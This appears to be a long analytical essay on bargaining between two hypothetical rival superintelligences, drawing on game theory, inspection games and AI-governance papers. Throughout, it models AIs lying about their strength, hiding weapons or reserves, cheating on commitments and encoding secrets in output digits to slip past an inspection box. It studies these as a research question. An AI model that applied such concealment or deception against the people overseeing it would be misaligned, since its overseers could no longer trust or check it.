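A secret weapon raises a harder problem, because proving that it exists may destroy its value. Suppose the thumbtack AI's chance of winning is 0.4 without the weapon and 0.7 with it, and the paperclip AI could quickly build a defence once it knew how the weapon worked. If the thumbtack AI shows the weapon, its chance drops back to 0.4. If it hides the weapon, the paperclip AI still believes that its own chance is 0.6 and that war is worth 0.5 to it, so it won't grant thumbtacks more than 0.5. War is worth 0.6 to the thumbtack AI, so it fights, leaving the paperclip AI with an expected 0.2. Both sides would have done better with any weight for thumbtacks between 0.6 and 0.8.

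A participant in the 2017 LessWrong thread on self-modification suggested a solution through an imagined conversation between two AIs, A and B. A demands a larger share because it would have the advantage in a war. B asks for proof, and A replies that proof would squander the advantage. B then proposes that they agree on a procedure for checking the information, and commits in advance to giving A a larger share if the check confirms A's claim. A accepts. B could make the commitment visible by building it into a successor AI while A watched.

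This works because B commits before it sees the weapon. A can then reveal the weapon safely, since B owes the larger share whether or not the weapon still works. With a weight of 0.7 for thumbtacks, the thumbtack AI gets more than the 0.6 it expects from war, and the paperclip AI keeps 0.3 instead of 0.2. An AI with no weapon would gain nothing from asking for this deal, because it would fail the check.

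Others in the thread were less sure. One objection was that A weakens itself just by saying it has an advantage, because B can start preparing for a surprise. If only AIs with secret weapons ask for a check, asking gives the secret away, but B learns nothing from A's taking part if every negotiator is checked routinely. An AI without a secret weapon might also agree to routine checks, as long as they exposed nothing else about it.

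A harder objection to answer is that A's advantage may be a way of cheating on commitments. Suppose A has found a flaw in the method both AIs use to bind themselves. If A reveals the flaw, B learns how to break the promise it made in exchange for the information. If A says nothing, it can benefit from B's promises while breaking its own. A could ask for something in advance, such as a transfer of computers, but B would have to hand it over before knowing whether A had anything to offer.

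B might also have secrets. To show A that its commitment is real, B may have to share the code of the successor that contains the commitment, and A could find those secrets in the code. One side may think that, because of its secret, war would leave it better off than a long negotiation in which it might be cheated.

### Disclosure on condition

DiGiovanni and Clifton proved a theorem about this kind of bargain in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*. In their model, each party has a type, which is everything it privately knows that bears on the outcome, such as its strength and the location of its weak spot. Chance determines the types, and both parties know the odds. Each party then chooses a device without seeing the other's choice. Each device can read the other, and has one rule for whether to disclose its owner's type and another for what to do in the game that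 follows.

To disclose conditionally, a party chooses a device that first checks whether the other party's device is the agreed one. If so, the device reveals its owner's type and carries out the agreed plan. If not, it reveals nothing and punishes the other party as severely as it can. Neither device waits for the other to reveal anything, so the parties don't get stuck over who goes first.

A party that submits a device other than the one the plan calls for learns nothing and faces punishment. It has no reason to do so if the plan gives each of its possible types at least what that type could get under punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that devices can sustain every achievable plan that meets this condition. That includes any efficient plan that meets it, where a plan is efficient if no change could make one party better off without making another worse off.

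In the weak-spot case, a strong thumbtack AI would reveal its strength and the spot, and in return the paperclip AI would grant thumbtacks a weight of 0.6 and leave the spot alone. The thumbtack AI gets 0.6 instead of the 0.5 it expects from war, and the paperclip AI gets 0.4 instead of 0.3. The Center on Long-Term Risk post describes a similar deal for a secret technology. The owner discloses its strength and the technology, and the rival commits not to use what it learns to harm the owner. They then settle the contest with a lottery that gives the owner the same chance of winning as war would.

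A weak thumbtack AI would gain by pretending to be strong, because the strong one gets a weight of 0.6. In an earlier theorem by the economist Françoise Forges, the parties can make binding commitments but can't prove their types (here, weak or strong), so the plan fails because a weak AI would lie. With conditional disclosure, the weight depends on what the thumbtack AI has proved, so a weak one can't get 0.6 by claiming to be strong.

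The theorem assumes that disclosures can be verified. In the model, a party can withhold the truth but can't disclose anything false, which amounts to a detection rate of 100 per cent and a false-alarm rate of zero. The theorem therefore shows what superintelligences would gain if they could verify each other's claims, but not whether they could. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that a party would also have to show that the code it shares really governs its behaviour. Being able to read each other's programs doesn't make the players honest, either. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites experiments in which language models playing games of this kind both cooperated and deceived.

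The model also gives both parties the same starting beliefs about how likely each type is. Dai's two AIs in front of the safe did not share such beliefs, and two minds from different galaxies may not either. A weapon the paperclip AI had never imagined would not be among the types it considered, so it could hardly promise terms for that weapon in particular. It could still make a general promise, such as a weight equal to whatever chance of winning the thumbtack AI can prove.

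The devices must carry out the threatened punishment even when it harms their owners. Between two AIs, punishment presumably means war. The punishing party must also keep its secrets from the deviator, who might otherwise use them to make the punishment less severe. The parties also need a random signal that both trust, since some plans involve lotteries. This is probably the easiest requirement to meet, because both could watch the same natural source of randomness, such as the flickering of a distant star.

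Finally, the parties have to choose matching devices, which means agreeing on a plan beforehand. The theorem allows any weight from 0.5 to 0.7 for the strong thumbtack AI, and the choice of plan affects whether the paperclip AI would consent. Suppose the plan gives thumbtacks 0.4 if their AI proves weak and 0.6 if it proves strong. The paperclip AI then expects 0.55, which is less than the 0.6 it expects from making a low offer and risking war. If the plan instead gives thumbtacks 0.6 for proof of strength and 0.3 otherwise, the paperclip AI expects 0.625 and should prefer the deal.

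The devices in the theorem cooperate only with the exact devices they expect, as Tennenholtz's programs do. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also wrote a program that simulates the other program and responds to its behaviour, building on Oesterheld's method. With a small probability, it discloses and cooperates without checking, so that two such programs don't simulate each other forever. This lets a cheat gain slightly. If the largest possible payoff is 1, the gain is at most about 0.02 when the probability is 1 per cent, and at most about 0.11 when it is 5 per cent.

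The programs also must not know how deep in a chain of simulations they are. Otherwise, a program could cooperate whenever it knew another program was simulating it and defect when the outcome was real. DiGiovanni and Clifton call the framework an idealised standard, beyond the abilities of today's human institutions and AI systems. They doubt that separately trained neural networks could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated.

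### How little a party has to reveal

Conditional disclosure would be unnecessary if a party could prove just the fact that matters. If the thumbtack AI could prove its chance of winning without revealing its weak spot, it could do so safely when its chance was high, and ordinary unravelling would then push weaker AIs to disclose theirs too. Cryptographic zero-knowledge proofs might make this possible, at least for claims about a computation.

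But some facts can't be revealed separately. In another of DiGiovanni and Clifton's examples, a village lies at the foot of a mountain and its warriors are camped somewhere on the slopes. The higher the camp, the stronger the warriors. In a war, the enemy will drop paratroopers as near the camp as it can guess, and the villagers want them to land far from their homes. A village with a low camp stays silent, because an enemy that has to guess will aim higher up the mountain. Although villages may reveal as much or as little as they like, when war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, they stay silent for about 62 per cent of possible camp positions, and all of those cases end in war. A superintelligence's strength might likewise be hard to describe without revealing how it fights.

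Rivals may be able to cooperate even if each is only partly open to inspection. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, had programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma with incomplete information about each other. The more a program could learn about its opponent, the more cooperation the programs could sustain in equilibrium. More cooperation also emerged when successful programs displaced others in a population. In this model, however, a designer decides what each program can observe, and no program can refuse. Two rival superintelligences would have to choose how much to reveal.

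Sharing source code could reveal too much, because a rival may be able to read private information in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest two remedies. A party might keep its secrets in a separate module and show only the code for its strategy. Or each AI could place a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's full code but can't affect anything outside. The copies work out what the two parties' programs would do and report only that. If a copy tries to send out information that the other party's program withholds, the box deletes its contents. The parties need no mediator, because operating the box requires no judgment.

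In the secret weapon example, the thumbtack AI's copy would show the weapon to the paperclip AI's copy inside the box. The two copies would agree that thumbtacks deserve a weight of 0.7, and the box would output that number. A whole percentage from 0 to 100 carries less than seven bits, far too little to explain how a weapon works, but the paperclip AI would still learn from it that its rival had something unexpected. A copy could also use the last digit as a code, reporting 71 for one kind of weapon and 72 for another, so the parties should fix the formula in advance and round the result. Better still, the box could pass the weight directly to a jointly built successor, so that neither original learned it until both had handed over their resources.

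A party might accept a box with a substantial risk of leaking. Suppose the box has probability *ℓ* of revealing the weapon, and that if it does, the thumbtack AI's chance of winning falls back to 0.4 and it settles for a weight of 0.4. It then expects 0.7 − 0.3*ℓ* from using the box and 0.6 from war, so it should consent if *ℓ* is below one third. If a leak would instead lead the paperclip AI to attack, leaving the thumbtack AI with only 0.3, *ℓ* must be below one quarter.

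The parties would have to build the box together so that both could trust it, and they would have to believe that the copies inside were genuine. The paperclip AI would also have to accept a result without ever seeing the reasons for it. Only its own copy can vouch for the result, and that copy has been in the box with a rival that may be good at persuasion. Engineers might limit that danger by giving the copies a narrow program for comparing forces that leaves no room for argument, if both sides could agree on one.

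### When the bargain comes too early

The discussion so far has assumed that both AIs have the technology for disclosure and enough time to use it. In their post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni doubt that either assumption would hold early in the development of advanced AI. Rival AGIs might be able to start a destructive war well before they could design successors or examine each other's inner workings. At that stage, they might be little better than people at proving what they know or keeping their promises.

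AIs that could rebuild themselves to be readable might still be unable to do so safely. Suppose two AIs are developing on the same planet, and each has an even chance of winning a war. Victory is worth 1, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. If one AI spends a year rebuilding itself, its chance of winning falls to 0.35. War is then worth 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 to its rival, more than the 0.5 the rival would get from an even merger. It will attack or demand better terms, so neither AI wants to rebuild first.

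If the two AIs rebuilt themselves at the same time, the odds would stay even. They could also take turns in small steps, each shifting the odds by a percentage point or two, because the rival is tempted to attack only once its chance of winning passes 0.6. But if a neural network has to be retrained from scratch, the work may not divide into small steps. Each AI would also have to see that the other was keeping pace while both were still hard to inspect.

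A commenter in the 2017 thread warned that a weaker side could drag out negotiations while it gained power. Suppose the thumbtack AI's chance of winning starts at 0.4 and rises by two percentage points a year, and merger weights are set by the odds on the day of signing. The paperclip AI expects 0.5 from fighting now and 0.6 − 0.02*n* from merging after *n* years, so if inspection would take more than five years, it would do better to attack at once. That would rule out slow methods such as pooling both sides' computers to search a mind for years. The parties could instead set the weights by the odds on the day they met, but the paperclip AI would then have to trust a growing rival to honour terms that it could later overturn.

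Early commitments can also be an obstacle to inspection. An AI that has bound itself to demand 70 per cent before meeting its rival may have no use for an inspection that shows it deserves 60. Clifton and his co-authors note that better disclosure doesn't remove this danger, because agents may have to commit while they are still unsure what others have committed to. They suggest that an agent could also commit to a second round of bargaining, and if necessary a third, in case its demand is incompatible with the other side's.

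If all this is right, the balance between mature superintelligences may come too late to matter among AIs that develop together. The first serious conflict could leave a single winner, or survivors whose commitments rule out a merger. The balance could still matter if the AIs reached an early truce. Two AIs that can't yet read each other's minds might stay out of each other's territory until they can, provided that each could detect an attack in time and neither grew much faster than the other.

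The paperclip and thumbtack AIs would both be mature when they met, so the detection rate at high ability is what matters for them. They might still be unable to disclose everything that matters. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk post, a civilisation's willingness to fight may depend on so many factors that a rival could learn it only by running resource-intensive simulations of how that civilisation would respond in various situations. If so, disclosure could be hard early on, before the tools exist, and again later, once the parties are too complicated to describe. The easiest time to merge might then be in between, although two AIs that first meet at the border between their galaxies can't choose to merge then.

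## How good detection must be for an honest merger

The paperclip and thumbtack AIs could merge honestly even if each would miss some of the other's lies. Inspection has to make lying too risky to be worthwhile, and it has to leave the other party confident enough to give up its own resources. A small model shows how much detection each condition requires. Its payoffs are invented, so the thresholds only illustrate what raises or lowers the requirement.

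Suppose the two AIs are now equally strong and have a prize of 1 to divide. In a war, each would have an even chance of winning the prize and would lose 0.1 from the fighting, so war is worth 0.4 to each. An honest merger gives each 0.5.

### What a lie is worth

Suppose the thumbtack AI exaggerates its strength. If the paperclip AI misses the lie, thumbtacks get a merger weight of 0.6. If it catches the lie, the thumbtack AI ends up with 0.4, the same as it would get from a war. At a detection rate of 50 per cent, lying gives it an expected weight of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, the same as honesty. At any higher rate, the thumbtack AI does better by telling the truth.

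Compared with honesty, let *G* be what a liar gains when the inspector misses the lie, and let *L* be what it loses when the inspector catches it. Lying is worse than honesty on average once the detection rate exceeds *G*/(*G* + *L*).

| Lie | Liar's payoff if missed | Liar's payoff if caught | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated strength | 0.6 | 0.4 | 50% |
| Exaggerated strength, with a penalty | 0.6 | 0.2 | 25% |
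| Hidden reserve that seizes everything | 1 | 0.4 | about 83% |
| Hidden reserve, with a penalty | 1 | 0.2 | about 63% |

A negotiator can choose which lie to tell, so the detection rate must exceed the threshold for each kind of lie. If the paperclip AI would catch 95 per cent of exaggerations but only 60 per cent of hidden reserves, the thumbtack AI will report its strength truthfully and hide a reserve.

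The penalty is hard to arrange because a party caught lying can still fight, which is worth 0.4 to it. Its rival cannot reduce its payoff to 0.2 unless the liar gave something up beforehand. Each AI could deposit assets worth 0.2 with a jointly built machine, which would return them if an inspection found no lie. But if the forfeited assets go to the accuser, the paperclip AI gains by accusing an honest partner. The machine would therefore have to decide for itself whether a party lied, or destroy the forfeited assets.

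False alarms make honesty less attractive. If the inspector wrongly flags one honest party in ten, and a wrongly accused party gets 0.4, an honest party's expected payoff is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.49. This raises the first threshold in the table from 50 to 55 per cent. A penalty still deters lying, but it also falls on honest parties who are wrongly accused. If a wrongly accused party gets 0.2 and the false-alarm rate is above one third, an honest AI would rather fight than submit to inspection.

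A stricter test catches more lies but raises more false alarms. The detector in the earlier example, with an AUROC of 0.95, catches about 61 per cent of liars if it flags 2 per cent of honest parties. That is well above the 51 per cent needed to deter exaggeration. Deterring a hidden reserve requires catching 85 per cent of liars, which the detector just exceeds if it flags about 10 per cent of honest parties. Some lie detectors for current models have scored this well, but only on models that had not prepared for inspection, and only on spoken lies, not hidden computers.

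### Inspection games

Game theorists have studied this kind of calculation since they began analysing arms control in the 1960s. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the field, which also covers other settings where inspection is compulsory. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) considers a state that might break a disarmament treaty it has signed. The state complies if its chance of escaping detection is below (*L* − *αF*)/(*G* + *L*), where *α* is the false-alarm rate and *F* is the loss a false alarm causes an honest state. With the payoffs above, the formula gives the same thresholds of 50, 25, 83 and 55 per cent.

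The theory also predicts that an inspector who cannot commit to inspecting will sometimes skip an inspection, and that the other side will sometimes cheat. False alarms harm the inspector too, so if it were sure that everyone complied, it would do better not to inspect, and cheating would then be worthwhile again.

Suppose the paperclip AI's inspections catch 90 per cent of hidden reserves, with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. A missed reserve leaves it with nothing, and any alarm, true or false, leads to a war worth 0.4 to it. By Avenhaus's formula, the thumbtack AI would then keep a reserve in about one negotiation in 37, the rate at which inspecting and not inspecting are equally good for the paperclip AI.

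The inspector can remedy this by announcing its procedure first and binding itself to it, which game theorists call inspector leadership. In Avenhaus's model, it should choose the least strict test that makes cheating no better than compliance for the other side, which then complies. A treaty organisation can publish its rules, and two rivals might get the same effect by jointly building an inspector that carries out the tests even if one of them has lost interest. A liar can prepare for an announced procedure, but the inspector can announce the odds of each check without revealing which ones it will make.

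### How much doubt the other side can accept

After the thumbtack AI has passed inspection, the paperclip AI also has to decide whether to merge. If the thumbtack AI has a hidden reserve and uses it to seize everything, the paperclip AI gets nothing. If the chance of this is *p*, merging is worth 0.5 × (1 − *p*), which is better than war only when *p* is below 20 per cent.

Suppose the paperclip AI initially puts the chance of a hidden reserve at 30 per cent, and its inspection catches half of hidden reserves and raises no false alarms. Of every 100 possible partners, 30 have a reserve and 15 of those pass, along with all 70 honest ones. The chance that a partner who passed has a reserve is 15/85, or about 18 per cent, so the paperclip AI should merge. It would still lose everything in more than one in six such mergers. If it initially put the chance of a reserve at 50 per cent, it would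 need a detection rate above 75 per cent to justify merging.

But at a detection rate of 50 per cent, an AI does better by keeping a reserve. Every AI able to hide one would do so, and the paperclip AI could not reasonably put the chance of a hidden reserve at 30 per cent unless most possible partners lacked the means or the inclination. If it thinks that any rival could hide a reserve without using up any of the prize, it should expect one, and a merger requires a detection rate above 83 per cent. Hiding a reserve may use up resources, though. If building and concealing it used up 0.2 of the prize, whatever happened afterwards, the threshold would fall to 50 per cent.

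These figures also assume that each AI values its items in proportion to their number. An example in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) shows how much this matters. Two great powers each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage, which would leave the winner with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. If each cares about the order of magnitude of its resources, it values this gamble only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give it 5,000.

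With these numbers, honesty is much easier in a merger. Seizing everything would raise a party from 5,000 units to 10,000, a small gain on this scale, while a failed attempt would return it to a gamble worth 100. A detection rate of only about 15 per cent would deter the attempt. The other party could accept up to a 46 per cent chance that its partner had a reserve.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers agreements between states about AI, likewise assumes that winning is worth at most about 1.5 times as much as cooperating, so a state would need odds of about three to one of winning the race before breaking an agreement looked rational. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) goes further and argues that no state would want to build superintelligence if it had even limited trust that others were not building it. Between parties like that,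 detection only has to keep suspicion low enough that neither side breaks the agreement. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible is a much harder partner, because the second half of the universe is worth as much to it as the first.

### Merging in steps

The AIs could merge a tenth of their resources at a time. Merging gives each side 0.1 more than war would, so each completed step brings each side 0.01. At each step, a cheat could take the partner's instalment, worth 0.05. If the partner catches the cheat, merging stops, and the cheat loses 0.01 for the current step and for every later one.

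At the first step the cheat can gain 0.05 or lose 0.1, so a detection rate of 33 per cent is enough to deter cheating. By the sixth step half of the benefit has already arrived, so the threshold rises to 50 per cent. At the last step the cheat risks only 0.01, and the threshold is back at 83 per cent.

A merger can fail at the first step because cheating is worthwhile at the last. If the detection rate is 60 per cent, both AIs can see that the tenth and last step invites cheating, so neither will take it. The ninth then becomes the last step and fails for the same reason, and so on back to the first. Forethought notes a similar danger in treaties renegotiated in stages. When both parties know that a deal will soon expire, they may race for the strongest bargaining position, and the deal may unravel.

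One solution is to make more of the benefit depend on finishing. Suppose half of it, 0.05, arrives only after the last step, perhaps because the AIs can then scrap their defences against each other. An AI that cheats at the last step now risks losing 0.055 to gain 0.05, so the threshold there is about 48 per cent, and a detection rate of 50 per cent is enough at every step. A deposit that the AIs get back at the end would work the same way.

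Steps do not help in this way against a party that transfers every instalment honestly and waits. Once the paperclip AI has given up its means of resistance, the thumbtack AI can still use its hidden reserve to take everything, a gain of 0.5. Steps can even make deterrence harder. If the thumbtack AI keeps the benefits of earlier steps whatever happens, it loses only 0.01 when caught just before the end, and deterring it takes a detection rate of about 98 per cent. Holding back the whole benefit until completion lowers the threshold only to the original 83 per cent.

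Merging in steps gives each side more chances to look for a reserve that the other is holding back. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who checks 8 of an organisation's 20 controls and notices a fault in any one of them 80 per cent of the time. A single audit catches a given fault 32 per cent of the time, and three audits catch it about 69 per cent of the time. Five would catch it about 85 per cent of the time, which would be enough to deter a hidden reserve if there were no false alarms.

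As with repeated tests of a copy, this works only if the audits are independent. False alarms also add up, so a 2 per cent rate in each of five inspections gives about 10 per cent overall. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, showed that if the timing of an alarm doesn't matter, the threshold for a single inspection also applies to these overall rates, and the inspector can collect evidence until the last stage before deciding. In a merger the timing matters a great deal, because each transfer leaves the victim less able to act on an alarm.

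von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, considers an inspector who has fewer inspections than there are stages, facing an opponent who can count them. One application is a series of thefts of nuclear material in which the last theft, the one that completes a bomb, is worth the most. Suppose there are three stages, one inspection and one planned theft, and being caught costs the thief as much as success would gain it. The inspector should then inspect at the first stage with a probability of 25 per cent, at the second with 25 per cent and at the third with 50 per cent. Holding the inspection back is worthwhile because the thief can steal safely once it is gone. If the inspector can bind itself to its random schedule, the opponent behaves for as long as inspections remain. Merging AIs should therefore keep a thorough inspection for just before the step that leaves either of them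 helpless.

After the last step of a merger, the only party left to respond to a violation is the successor. Arms control usually does not have this problem. In another of Avenhaus's models, one perfect check halfway through the year halves the penalty needed to keep a state honest, but the year also ends with a thorough inspection that finds any violation, and somebody is still there to respond to it.

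So the originals should shut down only once the successor can defeat any plausible hidden reserve. That may never happen if a small reserve could destroy everything. Forethought proposes something similar for states, which would grow in proportion to one another so that no single betrayal could be decisive. It worries that the decisive technology might be easy to build up in secret.

### Merger, division or war

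Suppose the two AIs can also avoid war by dividing the territory, which is worth 0.45 to each and does not require either to trust the other's account of its goals. The paperclip AI should now merge only if the chance that its partner has a hidden reserve is below 10 per cent. If it initially puts that chance at 30 per cent, it needs a detection rate of about 74 per cent.

Division also reduces what a liar loses by being caught, because a failed merger leaves it with 0.45 instead of 0.4. The detection probability needed to deter exaggerated strength therefore rises from 50 to about 67 per cent, and for a hidden reserve from 83 to about 91 per cent. A better fallback requires better inspection, but it also means the parties lose less by not merging.

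With these payoffs, the course the AIs take depends mostly on how often they would find a hidden reserve:

| Detection rate for a hidden reserve | What equal rivals could do |
|---|---|
| Above about 91% | Merge fully, with no penalties |
| 50% to 91% | Merge if each first deposits enough, otherwise divide the territory |
| Below 50% | Divide the territory if each would see an attack coming, otherwise fight |

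At the bottom of the middle range, each AI would have to deposit everything it could otherwise fall back on, so that an AI caught lying would get nothing. Few would agree to that while the inspection still raised false alarms. Smaller deposits are enough near the top of the range, and division looks more likely in the rest of it.

If the AIs divide territory instead of merging, each has to detect the other's preparations for a surprise attack. Suppose peace is worth 0.5 to each side and war costs the attacker 0.05. A surprise attack that wins 75 per cent of the time is then worth 0.70, and an attack the defender sees coming, which wins half the time, is worth 0.45. To deter an attack, each side has to notice preparations more than 80 per cent of the time. If a surprise attack won only 60 per cent of the time, noticing them half the time would be enough, and at 55 per cent a surprise attack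 would be worth no more than peace. So the AIs could keep a border between them with poor detection if defending is much easier than attacking. If attacking is easier and preparations are easy to hide, neither a merger nor a border is safe, and each side has a reason to strike first.

The defender also needs time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between a leading country and a follower to pause the development of advanced AI. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a country that secretly breaks it catches up. The other country then has less time to respond, and deterring a violation takes more monitoring. In Gan's illustrative example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months, or 32 months if monitoring costs half as much.

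Equal rivals are even harder to deter. In the example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a paused leader. If it has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Two equally capable superintelligences would be at the unfavourable end of this range, although distance might give the paperclip and thumbtack AIs more time.

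The trend in the detection rate affects when to merge. If detection improves as both sides advance, two AIs can divide the territory first and merge once the rate has passed the threshold. If it gets worse, waiting rules out a merger, so they have to merge early or accept a division. If it stays level, growth alone will not bring them closer to a merger, because the threshold depends on the ratio of *G* to *L*, not the size of the prize. The threshold would change if the amount each side stood to lose by going to war changed. If that loss were only 0.02 and division was impossible, a merger would be worth 0.02 more than fighting, and deterring a hidden reserve would take a detection rate of 96 per cent.

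### When partial credibility makes war likelier

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni warn in a Center on Long-Term Risk post that a small improvement in AIs' ability to prove things to each other could worsen the conflicts that private information and broken promises cause, even if perfect disclosure and commitment would remove them. Their reason is that an AI whose threats are more believable may make more of them. They say that some of the center's own modelling supports this, but they don't publish it there. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* cites the economist Thomas Schelling for a similar view, that credible commitments can stabilise agreements but also make threats more efficient.

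For example, with the payoffs above, suppose the paperclip AI announces that it will fight unless it gets a weight of 0.55. Both sides know the probability that this commitment is real. If it isn't, the paperclip AI will back down when refused and accept an even merger. An ordinary rival gets 0.45 by giving in. If it refuses, it gets 0.4 when the commitment is real and 0.5 when it isn't. But one rival in five has bound itself never to give in, and the paperclip AI can't tell which ones.

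If the commitment is real 40 per cent of the time, refusing is worth 0.46 to an ordinary rival, so every rival refuses. The paperclip AI gains nothing by threatening, so it merges on even terms. If the commitment is real 60 per cent of the time, refusing is worth only 0.44, and ordinary rivals give in. The paperclip AI expects about 0.53 from threatening and 0.5 from an even merger, so it threatens everyone. One rival in five refuses anyway, and war follows in 60 per cent of those cases, so the improvement raises the share of negotiations that end in war from zero to 12 per cent.

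Those wars would disappear if the paperclip AI could also inspect its rival's commitments before making its threat, since it would gain nothing by threatening a rival that could not give in. But the inspection would also show it which rivals were free to give in, and it could go on threatening those. The two AIs would be safer if they learned to read commitments before they learned to display their own, though a method that allows one will often allow the other.
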